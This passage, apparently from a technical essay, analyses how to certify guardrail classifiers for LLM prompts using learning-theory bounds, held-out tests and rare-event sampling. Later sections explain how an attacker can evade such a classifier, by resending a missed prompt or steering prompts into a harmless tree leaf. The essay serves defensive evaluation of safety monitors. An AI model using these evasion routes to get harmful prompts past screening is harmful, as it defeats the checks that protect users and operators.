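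| Method | Mean test accuracy | Data sets where it was best or tied | Mean number of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 78.46% | 6 | 37.0 |
| Cost-complexity | 77.78% | 4 | 6.2 |
| Reduced-error | 79.16% | 5 | 7.3 |
| Kearns–Mansour | 80.19% | 11 | 15.6 |
| Shawe-Taylor bound | 80.03% | 14 | 12.0 |

The methods based on bounds beat the standard methods by roughly one to two percentage points on average, and they kept about twice as many leaves. The method using the Shawe-Taylor bound also ran more than three times as fast as cost-complexity pruning, because it needs no cross-validation for each new data set.

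This supports using the bound to choose between trees, but it is much weaker support for using it as a certificate, because both methods needed adjusting. Leboeuf and colleagues found that the Kearns–Mansour formula overestimated the error so badly that it was unusable, so they fitted its constant by cross-validation, trying values down to 10^(−20). In their own method, they found that the penalty for size outweighed the penalty for mistakes, and they corrected this by dividing δ very unevenly, in proportions tuned on one of the 25 data sets. With their setting, each training mistake adds about 31/m to the bound instead of 2/m, so any tree with a training error above 3.2% has a bound over 100%. The bound can still rank such trees correctly, because ranking depends only on the balance between mistakes and size.

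### Two rates

Learning theorists usually leave out the constants and ask how the number of labels grows as ε shrinks. In the realizable setting, where some classifier in the class labels every example correctly, the bound for classifiers that fit all their training labels leads to a requirement of order

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The agnostic setting drops that assumption, and ε then means the excess error over the best classifier in the class. Here the requirement is of order

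(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Halving ε thus roughly doubles the number of labels needed in the realizable setting and quadruples it in the agnostic one. The difference comes from the symmetrisation step. If a tree makes no training mistakes, all its mistakes fell in the ghost half, which is extremely unlikely for a bad tree. If it makes mistakes in both halves, the proof has to rule out an uneven split, and moderately uneven splits often happen by chance. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, cite an older result that connects the two cases. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap between training error and true error is of order (d + √(dk))/m for a classifier that makes k training mistakes. This is d/m when k = 0 and of order √(d/m) when k is a fixed share of m.

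A guardrail is nearly always in the agnostic setting, since there is little reason to think that a depth-4 tree on an embedding could label every prompt correctly. Trees on real-valued features then need at least on the order of 1/ε² labelled examples, even when each prompt has one correct label with no randomness, as is often the case. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number needed in this case depends on the diameter of the class, which is the largest number of examples on which two of its classifiers can disagree. The requirement grows like 1/ε, apart from logarithms, when the diameter is finite, but an earlier result by Ben-David and Ruth Urner shows that 1/ε² is unavoidable when it is infinite. Trees on real-valued features have infinite diameter because one tree can flag everything and another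 nothing.

### Removing the logarithm

In the realizable setting, a learning algorithm in general needs at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labels. This differs from the requirement above by a factor of log(1/ε), and for about thirty years nobody knew whether an algorithm could close the gap. For every d, there are classes for which any algorithm that returns a single member of the class needs the extra factor. Majority votes can avoid it because a vote among trees need not itself be a tree in the class.

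Steve Hanneke found the first optimal algorithm in 2016. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) explains how it works. The algorithm divides the sample into four parts and calls itself three times on the first part. Each call leaves out one of the other three parts and adds the remaining two to every training set it uses. Classifiers from one call were therefore not trained on the part it left out, while those from the other two calls fit that part perfectly. Where the first group is wrong, the others are mostly right, so they outvote it. The drawback is that the algorithm trains about m^0.79 classifiers for m examples, or roughly 3,150 for 26,000 examples.

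Larsen proved that bagging, the resampling method at the core of random forests, also achieves the optimal rate. Training 18 ln(2m/δ) classifiers on random resamples is enough, which is about 250 for m = 26,000 examples and δ = 5%. The d in the result is the VC dimension of the individual classifiers, so adding trees doesn't weaken the guarantee, an advantage over the count for whole ensembles in the previous section.

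Later work has made the algorithms simpler or less computationally demanding. Høgsgaard found an optimal algorithm that never trains a classifier on more than 550d examples at a time, although for d = 265 that is still about 146,000. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that a majority vote of three classifiers is enough if each trains on its own third of the data. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three are wrong, and they showed that two classifiers trained on separate data rarely make the same mistakes. *The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) reaches the same rate with a randomised vote of five, by limiting how much can be inferred from the classifier's mistakes about which examples it trained on.

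None of these results gives a useful certificate for an actual forest. Most leave the constant unspecified, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy give one of 10^7. For d = 265 and δ = 5%, guaranteeing an error of at most 5% with their bound takes about 54 billion labels. The logarithmic factor that this work removed is only about 3 at ε = 5%, so the constant matters far more.

The assumptions are also a poor fit. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) points out that Hanneke's algorithm, bagging and the vote of three all take a majority vote of classifiers that fit their own samples perfectly. The theorems also require some tree in the class to label the whole population correctly. The forest that Ahmed and colleagues trained requires at least two examples in every leaf, so its trees may mislabel some of their training examples. Allowing deeper trees makes a perfect fit more plausible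 but raises d. Trees with 13,000 leaves, the most that theirs could have, can shatter at least 13,000 examples. That makes d/m at least one half, so the guarantee would be useless even if the constant were 1.

### How much of the looseness is avoidable

Critics usually object that class-wide bounds are far too loose. Testing one finished tree takes only 59 held-out labels for ε = 5% and 299 for ε = 1%, if the tree makes no mistakes on them. Defenders have replied by tightening the proof and by replacing tree size with a measure that depends on the data.

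The standard proof uses rough inequalities to bound the chance that mistakes fall unevenly between the training sample and the ghost sample. In their 2021 paper, Leboeuf and colleagues computed this chance exactly with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and solved for the largest error consistent with the observed mistakes. They also noticed that the ghost sample can be any size because it is imaginary. A larger one represents the population more faithfully but gives the trees more examples to label, so the best size is in between. For depth-4 trees with no mistakes, a ghost sample nine times the size of the training sample works well.

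The following table compares the number of labels that each bound requires for such a tree at δ = 5%.

| Bound | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes, using a VC dimension of 265 | 120,000 | 737,000 |
| Shawe-Taylor, using the growth function | 21,000 | 116,000 |
| No mistakes, using the growth function | 15,000 | 82,000 |
| Hypergeometric tail inversion, using the growth function | 5,500 | 31,000 |

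The hypergeometric method thus cuts the Shawe-Taylor figures by almost three quarters with no extra assumptions. It helps little with the boosted model. With 26,000 training prompts and no mistakes, the bound on that model's error falls from 555% to about 99%.

Mathematically stronger rates do not always help. In the agnostic setting, a technique called chaining removes the logarithm from the class-wide bound, but Leboeuf and colleagues calculate that one such bound beats Vapnik's original only when m is above roughly 10^335 × d. A bound that covers every tree on every possible population also needs at least the order of d/ε labels, however much it is improved. For depth-4 trees, d is at least 88, so at ε = 5% this minimum is 1,760 labels, up to a constant factor.

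To do better, a bound has to take account of the actual data. Golea, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Generalization in decision trees and DNF*, argue that a large tree is effectively simple if most examples end up in a few of its leaves. Let P_i be the share of the training examples that reach leaf i of a tree with N leaves. The effective number of leaves is

N_eff = N × (1 − Σ(P_i − 1/N)²).

For a tree that fits all its training labels, their bound is of order √(N_eff/m), ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the individual tests. If 16 leaves share the examples equally, N_eff is 16. If one leaf receives 90% and the others share the rest equally, N_eff is about 4. But if two leaves receive half each and the other 14 are empty, N_eff is 9, although the tree behaves like a single split. Mansour and McAllester criticise the measure for this. The bound also has an unspecified constant, and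 it shrinks like 1/√m, whereas the ordinary bound for a tree that makes no training mistakes shrinks nearly like 1/m. The new bound is therefore better only when N_eff is very small compared with N, the total number of leaves.

Mansour and McAllester instead cut the tree near the root and penalize each subtree according to its own size and the number of examples that reach it. This helps when a large subtree handles only a few examples. If x = |T| ln 2/(2m), the main part of the penalty can fall from √x towards x, but no further for a reasonably pruned tree. For the 332-bit tree with 26,000 labels, that is a fall from 6.7 percentage points towards 0.4. Getting close to 0.4 requires a very lopsided tree and a sample large enough to make several additional terms negligible. The penalty barely falls for a complete tree with evenly filled leaves.

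For ensembles, the corresponding idea is the margin. Golea and colleagues quote a theorem by Robert Schapire and co-authors, which bounds the error of a weighted vote by the share of training examples with a margin of at most θ, plus a term of order

√((d log²(m/d)/θ² + log(1/δ)) / m),

where d is again the VC dimension of a single tree. The number of trees does not appear, but the bound is still too weak to certify a guardrail trained on 26,000 prompts. With d = 265 and a margin of 0.1, the extra term is about 4.6 times an unspecified constant. Even if every training prompt had a margin above 0.5, the term would be about 0.93 times that constant.

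## The case for testing one finished classifier on held-out labels

An engineer can avoid most of the labelling that a class-wide bound requires by finishing the classifier first and then testing it on fresh labels. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 59 held-out examples, its error is at most 5% with 95% confidence. This holds for a classifier of any size, including a stump, a tree of depth 4, and Reflex-Guard's 250-tree XGBoost model, which would need about 9.7 million labels under the class-wide bound.

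### Why the VC dimension drops out

Let θ be the error of the finished classifier f on the population P, meaning the probability that f mislabels an example drawn at random from P. Over m independent draws, the number of mistakes has a binomial distribution with parameters m and θ, as Hsu (2023) notes in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*. The number of trees, splits and features can affect this distribution only by changing θ.

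The ghost-sample proof contains the factor τ(2m) because any labelling the class can produce might fit the examples by luck. A classifier fixed before the examples are drawn gives them only one labelling, so the factor becomes 1.

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) describes the method as an exchange between a learner and a verifier, in which the learner must first commit to a classifier without any knowledge of the test examples. For a guardrail, the commitment must include the preprocessor, the embedding model and the threshold. Raising Reflex-Guard's threshold from 0.25 to 0.30 would produce a different classifier with a different θ, and an engineer who picked the new threshold by looking at the test labels would have broken the commitment.

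The method works even if no tree labels the whole population correctly and careful annotators would disagree on some prompts. Langford points out that the only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from the population.

### Counting labels when there are no mistakes

Suppose the classifier's true error is above ε. The probability that it gets n independent examples right in a row is then less than (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

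n = ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With δ = 5%, the formula gives 59 labels for ε = 5%, 299 for ε = 1% and 2,995 for ε = 0.1%, rounded up. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) uses the same formula for manufactured parts, with "reliability" in place of 1 − ε.

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so a clean test of n examples gives a bound of about 3/n, called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular injury can rule out a rate above 3% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 2%.

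Extra confidence requires fairly few additional labelled examples. Cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises the count for ε = 1% from 299 to 459, but cutting ε by a factor of ten multiplies the count by ten. This is why Kaur (2026) finds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a modest benchmark can certify a category of harm above a calculable rate, while no passive benchmark of feasible size can do so below it.

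### Allowing for mistakes

Few guardrails get through a long test without a mistake. For those that don't, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, which Langford calls the test set bound. Suppose the classifier makes k mistakes on m examples. For each possible error rate p, calculate the probability of seeing k mistakes or fewer:

C(m,0)(1 − p)^m + C(m,1)p(1 − p)^(m−1) + … + C(m,k)p^k(1 − p)^(m−k).

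We discard each error rate p for which a classifier with error p would do at least this well on the test with probability less than δ. The bound is the largest p that remains. It can fall below the true error θ only if we discard θ, which by definition happens less than a fraction δ of the time.

The following table gives the number of labels that the bound requires at 95% confidence.

| Mistakes on the test | To certify 5% | To certify 1% | To certify 0.1% |
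|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 | 16,959 |

The first mistake increases the number of labelled examples required the most, by 58%. With ten mistakes in 336 examples, the observed error is 3.0% and the upper bound on the true error is 5%.

A longer test that allows a few mistakes is often better than a short one that allows none, because the short test fails many good classifiers. Getting all of 59 examples right certifies an error rate of at most 5%, and so does making at most five mistakes on 208 examples. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing the first test, but a 98% chance of passing the second.

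The operator has to fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose the plan is to stop at 59 labels if there are no mistakes, and to continue to 93 if there is exactly one. A classifier with a 5% error rate passes at the first stage with probability 4.8% and at the second with probability 2.6%. The plan therefore wrongly certifies such a classifier 7.5% of the time, even though each row of the table is correct for a test of fixed length.

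Simpler formulas can require more labels than necessary or give unsafe bounds. One common bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to the observed error, so a test with no observed errors needs 600 labels for ε = 5% and 14,979 for ε = 1%. It doesn't account for a binomial count varying much less when the error rate is near zero.

The usual error bar, two standard errors either side of the observed rate, has the opposite fault. If the classifier makes no mistakes, even on only 20 examples, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies that the classifier is perfect. Langford trained decision trees on a range of public data sets and found zero-width intervals, as well as intervals that extended below 0 or above 1. In simulations with 100 examples, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) found that intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of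 the time did so 92.5% of the time.

Bowyer and his co-authors don't recommend Clopper–Pearson either, because they consider it too conservative. They prefer the Wilson interval (a corrected normal approximation) or a Bayesian interval. These suit error bars on a benchmark, where an interval needs to be accurate on average over many possible error rates. A certificate, however, has to hold at every error rate. The one-sided Wilson bound would certify an error rate below 5% after 52 examples with no errors, but a classifier whose error rate is just above 5% passes that test 6.9% of the time. The Bayesian method with a uniform prior requires 58 examples, one fewer than Clopper–Pearson.

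Software often reports a two-sided interval, which can also cause confusion because it reserves half of δ for a lower limit. With 59 clean examples, the upper limit is then 6.1%, and reaching 5% takes 72. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt.

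### Separate certificates for misses and false alarms

The same reasoning applies within each class, so only harmful prompts count towards certifying the miss rate, and only harmless prompts count towards certifying the false-alarm rate. Certifying that both rates are at most 1% takes 299 harmful and 299 harmless prompts, with no mistakes on either. If a set of 299 prompts is half harmful, a perfect score certifies only about 2% for each rate.

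On a small test, the bound can be well above the observed error rate. The random forest in Nguyen and colleagues' clinical detector missed 11 of 61 jailbreaks (18%) and flagged 17 of 220 harmless prompts (8%) on the final test. If these were independent draws, the bounds would be about 28% for the miss rate and 11% for the false-alarm rate. Reflex-Guard's test was larger, with about 146 misses in 2,568 harmful prompts. If those prompts were an i.i.d. sample of the harmful traffic, the bound on the miss rate would be 6.5%, only 0.8 points above the observed rate.

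Each of these bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one could be wrong up to 10% of the time. An operator who wants 95% confidence in both together can assign half of δ to each. The clean-test counts then rise from 59 to 72 for ε = 5% and from 299 to 368 for ε = 1%.

The false-alarm rate is usually much cheaper to certify, since nearly all traffic is harmless. It may not even take human labels. If a share π of the traffic is harmful, then

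share flagged = π × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate,

so the false-alarm rate can't exceed the share flagged divided by 1 − π. When harmful prompts are rare, the operator can simply count how often the guardrail fires. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar for a guardrail built from language models and simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They ran it on production traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05%, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier system. That number contains almost no information about misses, which the team investigated separately with more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

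### When harmful prompts are rare

Getting 299 harmful prompts is easy if someone writes them, but hard if they have to be a random sample of those in real traffic. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful. Finding 299 harmful ones takes about 2.99 million random draws on average, and a person has to label every draw because nobody knows in advance which are harmful. At ten seconds a prompt, that is about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. Certifying a miss rate of 0.1% would take ten times as long.

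Rates this low occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These are signs of distress rather than attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to a classifier that has to detect them.

*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows why estimating recall takes more labels than estimating accuracy when harmful examples are rare. To estimate an accuracy G with standard error w, random sampling needs G(1 − G)/w² labels. Estimating a recall of G with the same standard error needs G(1 − G)/(w²π), because only a fraction π of the sampled examples are harmful. With G = 95%, w = one percentage point and π = 1 in 10,000, accuracy takes 475 labels and recall takes 4.75 million.

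Measuring misses as a share of all traffic is no easier. If the guardrail misses 5% of the harmful prompts, only one in 200,000 sampled prompts is a missed harmful one. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare failures, reports that measuring even a 1-in-100,000 event to within 10% takes about 10 million random trials.

An operator could instead settle for the weaker claim that at most one in 10,000 of the prompts the guardrail lets through is harmful. Certifying this would take a random sample of about 30,000 such prompts, none of them harmful. But the certificate would be worthless in this example, because a guardrail that never blocks anything already meets that standard.

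Because harmful prompts are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can also mean that most flagged prompts are harmless. If 100 prompts in a million are harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% flags about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Even if the classifier catches all 100 harmful prompts, only about one flagged prompt in six is harmful.

Low prevalence is the main statistical reason why evaluators turn to red-team sets. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, collecting as many harmful prompts as Reflex-Guard's 2,568 would take about 26 million random draws. Red-team sets supply enough harmful examples by drawing from a different population. OpenAI gives low prevalence as its reason for adding tests with examples that it chose because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

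### Sampling more efficiently

Stratified sampling is one way to concentrate labels where they are most informative while still estimating error rates for the original population. It divides the unlabelled traffic into groups, such as bands of the classifier's score, samples each group separately, and weights the results by each group's known size. It helps if error rates differ between the groups.

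Importance sampling picks some prompts more often than others and corrects for this by weighting the results. If the sampler is ten times as likely as a random draw to pick a prompt, a mistake on that prompt counts as one tenth of a mistake. The estimate is right on average if every prompt the classifier might get wrong has some chance of being picked. It becomes unstable if the classifier makes mistakes on prompts the sampler rarely picks, because each of those mistakes carries a very large weight.

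Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined the two methods at Amazon. Their tests included a proprietary XGBoost model that misclassified 0.44% of 342,035 examples. They measured efficiency as the mean squared error of plain random sampling divided by that of the method under test, so a value of 4 means the method is roughly as accurate as random sampling with four times as many labels.

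| Method | 500 labels | 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | 2.57 | 2.43 |
| Importance sampling | 4.18 | 4.86 |
| Both combined | 6.32 | 4.53 |

With 500 random labels, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.30 percentage points, two thirds of the error rate. The combined method cuts the standard error to about 0.12 points.

The gains depend on how well the scores predict mistakes. On a small breast cancer data set, importance sampling had an efficiency of 0.92, slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method reached 1.65. On a set of handwritten digits with 80 labels, importance sampling did better alone (3.44) than in combination (2.20). Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that combining the methods beats stratified sampling only if the weighting reduces the variance within groups on average. An operator can't confirm that condition without labels.

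When nobody knows in advance where the mistakes are, Marchant and Rubinstein label examples in batches and use each batch to update a model of which prompts are worth labelling next. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven test cases. They prove that, as the number of labels grows, the estimate converges to the true value and its distribution approaches a normal distribution. This asymptotic guarantee is weaker than a certificate, which has to hold for the number of labels the operator has.

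All these methods are hard to apply to guardrails because the most important misses have low scores. Suppose 10 million prompts include 1,000 harmful ones, and a second detector puts 900 of these in its top 1%. Finding 299 harmful prompts by random sampling takes about 33,000 labels within that top 1%, compared with 2.99 million across the full set. If the guardrail catches all 299, its miss rate on harmful prompts in the top 1% is at most 1%. But it could still miss all of the other 100, which would allow an overall miss rate as high as 10.9%. Those 100 are scattered among 9.9 million prompts, so they are harder to find than harmful prompts in the full set.

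More generally, suppose an importance sampler picks every prompt at least c times as often as a random draw would. If the mistakes are among the prompts it undersamples most, each draw finds one with probability only cε, so a clean test needs about 3/(cε) labels. Since c cannot exceed 1, importance sampling never reduces the number of labels needed for a clean-test certificate that has to hold wherever the mistakes are. It can still be worth using with a safeguard, such as taking half the draws from ordinary traffic. Then c is at least one half, so certifying an overall error of 5% takes at most 119 clean labels instead of 59, and the other half of the draws can go to suspicious prompts.

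### What held-out testing costs

Labels in a held-out set can't help train the classifier. Langford calls this a serious drawback and notes that for some learning problems the extra examples would cut the error from 50% to zero. In his comparison, a bound that let the classifier train on all the data sometimes beat a test on a held-out 20%, mainly on the smaller data sets.

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, examined the case where the objection should be strongest, with only 30 to 60 labelled examples in total. They compared held-out testing with PAC-Bayes bounds, which can use every label for both training and certification. The user chooses a probability distribution over classifiers before seeing the data, and the bound loosens the further training moves that distribution. On artificial problems with one feature, they tuned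 both the learning method and the bound to give the tightest guarantee. PAC-Bayes was competitive with a simplified test set bound, but the exact binomial version still gave tighter guarantees.

A guardrail with thousands of labels loses little training data by holding some back for testing. Holding back 299 of Reflex-Guard's 13,000 harmful training prompts would remove 2.3% of them from training. The clinical detector is a harder case, because even a perfect score on its 61 test jailbreaks would have certified only that its miss rate was at most about 5%.

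The other objection is that the certificate covers only one version of the classifier. Operators retrain guardrails when new attacks appear, and even retraining the same model on the combined training and test data produces an untested classifier. A class-wide bound would cover the retrained tree as well.

Testing each new version on fresh labels takes fewer labels than a class-wide bound until there are dozens of versions. The tightest class-wide bound for depth-4 trees needs about 31,000 labels to certify an error rate of at most 1% when the classifier makes no mistakes on them. With the same number of labels, an operator could test 45 successive versions on 677 fresh examples each. If none of the 45 made a mistake, each would be certified at 1%, with 95% confidence that all 45 certificates hold. The versions could be ensembles of any size.

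The prompts may not have to be new each time either. A harmful prompt stays harmful when the guardrail changes, so testers can reuse its label for the next version, provided nobody used the earlier test results to build that version. OpenAI has tried a related approach with language models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers take real conversations, have an unreleased model rewrite the next response, and count how often a given problem appears. After release, they measure again on live traffic and compare the result with the prediction.

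## The case that no random sample certifies a classifier against an attacker

A held-out certificate applies to prompts that arrive at random, but an attacker chooses which prompts to send. Suppose a guardrail catches all of 2,995 harmful prompts drawn from ordinary traffic, which certifies a miss rate of at most 0.1%. If an attacker finds one harmful prompt that gets through, they can send it a thousand times and the guardrail will miss it every time, so the miss rate on the attacker's prompts is 100%. The certificate is still correct because it covered only ordinary traffic.

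*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to show that no classifier that must give a verdict on every example can avoid high error rates. More labels don't help. A larger clean test lowers the upper bound on the miss rate, but never to zero. Even if the true miss rate were zero, the guardrail could still miss harmful prompts that ordinary users never send.

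The certificate does limit how quickly an attacker can expect to find a miss by random search. If the miss rate is exactly 0.1%, someone who draws harmful prompts at random from the same population needs 1,000 tries on average to find a miss, and has a 95% chance of finding one within 2,995 tries. The certificate required the same number of labels, so the attacker's search takes about as much work as the test, without the labelling. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) note in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that stronger or adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that had looked sound when proposed.

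### One harmless leaf

In a single tree, the attacker gains more than one prompt. The tree gives the same verdict everywhere in a leaf, so it misses every harmful prompt that lands in a harmless leaf. Its overall miss rate is therefore

miss rate = sum of q_i over the harmless leaves,

where q_i is the share of harmful prompts that reach leaf i. A random test estimates this sum for ordinary traffic, but an attacker can change the shares. If only 0.1% of ordinary harmful prompts reach a particular harmless leaf, the tree looks excellent on the test, and an attacker who always aims for that leaf always gets through.

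The leaf can also cover a large region of the embedding space. In a tree of depth 4, the path to a leaf has four tests, so it restricts at most four of the embedding's 384 numbers. The rest can take any values the embedding model can produce. Whether someone can write a harmful prompt that reaches a given leaf depends on that model, but a tree has this weakness unless every leaf that harmful text can reach classifies text as harmful.

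The XGBoost version of Reflex-Guard is a boosted model, and the tests in all its trees together confine a prompt to a box with at most 768 sides, two for each feature. All prompts in that box get the same score. The box is usually much smaller than a leaf of a single tree, so a reworded prompt is more likely to leave it, but an exact copy always stays inside.

### Abstaining after seeing the test batch

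Goldwasser and her co-authors ask what a classifier can guarantee when the test examples are arbitrary. They change the usual setting in two ways, both of which are necessary. The classifier may abstain, which for a guardrail could mean sending the prompt to a human reviewer, and it receives the whole batch of unlabelled test examples before deciding where to abstain. Without abstention, it has to guess on examples unlike anything in its training data. It needs the batch to detect repetition, because a missed prompt may look ordinary until it appears 3,000 times.

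The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from the ordinary population. Another n examples then come from the same population, and an attacker who knows h, the training data and the algorithm replaces any number of them. The algorithm then receives the altered batch and chooses which examples to accept.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, makes the choice in four steps:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all n training labels, and provisionally accept the whole test batch.
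2. Search the same class for a classifier c that also fits the training labels but disagrees with h on as many of the accepted test examples as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a fraction ε of the batch, reject every example on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h's verdict on the examples that remain.

In step 2, the algorithm scores each candidate c by the share of the batch on which c disagrees with h, minus n + 1 times the share of the training examples on which they disagree. A single disagreement on the training data therefore lowers the score by more than disagreement on the entire batch could raise it.

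The proof that few errors remain assumes that the correct labelling, f, belongs to the class. Since h fits the training labels, f agrees with h on every training example and is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on accepted examples making up more than a fraction ε of the batch, f would disagree with h on those examples and the algorithm could not have stopped. An attacker who fills 10% of the batch with one prompt that h misses therefore fails when ε is 5%.

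The algorithm must also avoid rejecting too many ordinary examples. It never rejects a training example, and ordinary test examples come from the same population, so a VC argument limits how many of them it can reject. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The accepted region therefore depends on up to 1/ε classifiers, which makes the limit on ordinary rejections of order d/(εn), ignoring logarithms. Setting this limit equal to ε gives an error of order √(d/n), so the algorithm needs on the order of d/ε² labels to reach error ε.

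When training and test examples come from the same population, the corresponding requirement is d/ε. With d = 265, the upper limit for a depth-4 tree, and ε = 5%, the two expressions give

d/ε = 5,300 and d/ε² = 106,000.

Allowing an arbitrary test batch therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/ε, or 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. With its published constants and δ = 5%, the theorem requires about 4.9 million labelled examples, plus a test batch of the same size. Directly counting the labellings of depth-4 trees reduces the number of labelled examples to about 168,000, compared with 15,000 for ordinary traffic using the same method.

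Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the square root is unavoidable in general. For every d, there is a class of VC dimension d on which every algorithm's errors plus ordinary rejections are at least of order √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled examples from the population it will face. Against an attacker who edits the batch, the labelled set and the batch must each contain on the order of d/ε² examples. The theorem shows only that such classes exist, so depth-4 trees might need fewer examples.

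### How far this protects a guardrail

Goldwasser's team tested the idea on handwritten letters. They trained a random forest of 100 trees on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters, and it had an error of 3.6% on ordinary images. For each letter, they took one image that the forest got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies, changing a single pixel very slightly each time. These copies made up half of a test batch of 48,000. A second forest learned to distinguish training images from test images, and the system abstained on images that this forest clearly identified as test images. With a suitable threshold, the system had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary images. SelectiveNet, a neural network that decides when to abstain without seeing the batch, failed on the copies. The experiment used a simplified, one-round version of an algorithm related to Rejectron, and the attack was easy to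 detect because half the batch consisted of copies of eight images.

A smaller attack is harder to stop, because ε is a share of the whole batch. With ε = 5%, an attacker whose prompts make up 4% of the traffic could get every one of them through without violating the guarantee. If the attack is 0.1% of traffic and the operator wants to be sure of stopping at least half of it, ε has to be 0.05%, which makes d/ε² about a billion.

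The guarantee also requires that some tree in the class label everything correctly. If the best tree errs on a share η of both the ordinary and the altered populations, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate and the rate of rejecting ordinary prompts are both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1% and 7.9% for η = 5%. Assuming that η is small on the altered population also restricts the attacker, who would prefer to send the prompts that the best tree gets wrong.

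*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest known bound for imperfect classifiers. If the best tree errs on 1% of each population and the system may reject 10% of ordinary prompts, the bound on errors among all incoming prompts can be as high as 21% plus ε. The paper's algorithm also requires training data with a fairly regular distribution, such as yes-or-no features in which every combination is equally likely. Embeddings of real prompts are unlikely to be distributed that way.

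Computation is another obstacle. Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the classifier in the class with the fewest errors, and the usual greedy algorithms for growing trees don't guarantee this. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that this search is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Learning with abstention is also hard for conjunctions, which are lists of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold, like the path to a single leaf. With no restriction on the data, it is at least as hard as ordinary learning of any "or" of such lists, for which no efficient algorithm was known when they wrote. They also proved that, when the populations can be anything, learning with the option to reject individual examples is computationally equivalent to learning with the option to reject only the whole batch,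 although the latter looks easier.

Most guardrails must answer each prompt immediately, so they can't wait for a batch of prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a daily check could still help an offensive-image detector, because the platform can take images down later. A chatbot would already have sent the harmful reply by then.

A newer line of work handles prompts one at a time. Ordinary prompts arrive at random, the attacker inserts any number of others, and the classifier is not penalized for abstaining on the inserted ones. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) gives an algorithm for the case where the distribution of ordinary prompts is known. Its errors and wrongful abstentions over T prompts total at most the order of d² log T. Ignoring an unspecified constant, for d = 265 and a million prompts this is about 970,000, nearly the number of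 prompts, so the bound is almost useless. For 100 million prompts it is about 1.3 million, or 1.3%.

When the distribution of ordinary examples is unknown, the 2023 algorithm covers only special classes, including axis-parallel boxes, which are the shape of a tree's leaves. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extended this coverage to every class of finite VC dimension, provided the attacker is oblivious. An oblivious attacker chooses insertions without reacting to the classifier's verdicts. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) credits Yu and Blanchard with the first guarantee of this generality. Someone probing a guardrail does react to its verdicts, so the guarantee does not cover them.

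### Attackers who can make only limited changes

Another way to get a guarantee is to limit what the attacker can do. In robust learning, each example x comes with a known set U(x) of altered versions that the attacker may substitute for it. The robust error of a classifier is the probability that a random example has at least one version in U(x) that the classifier gets wrong. For numeric features, U(x) is often a box in which each feature may change by at most a radius ρ.

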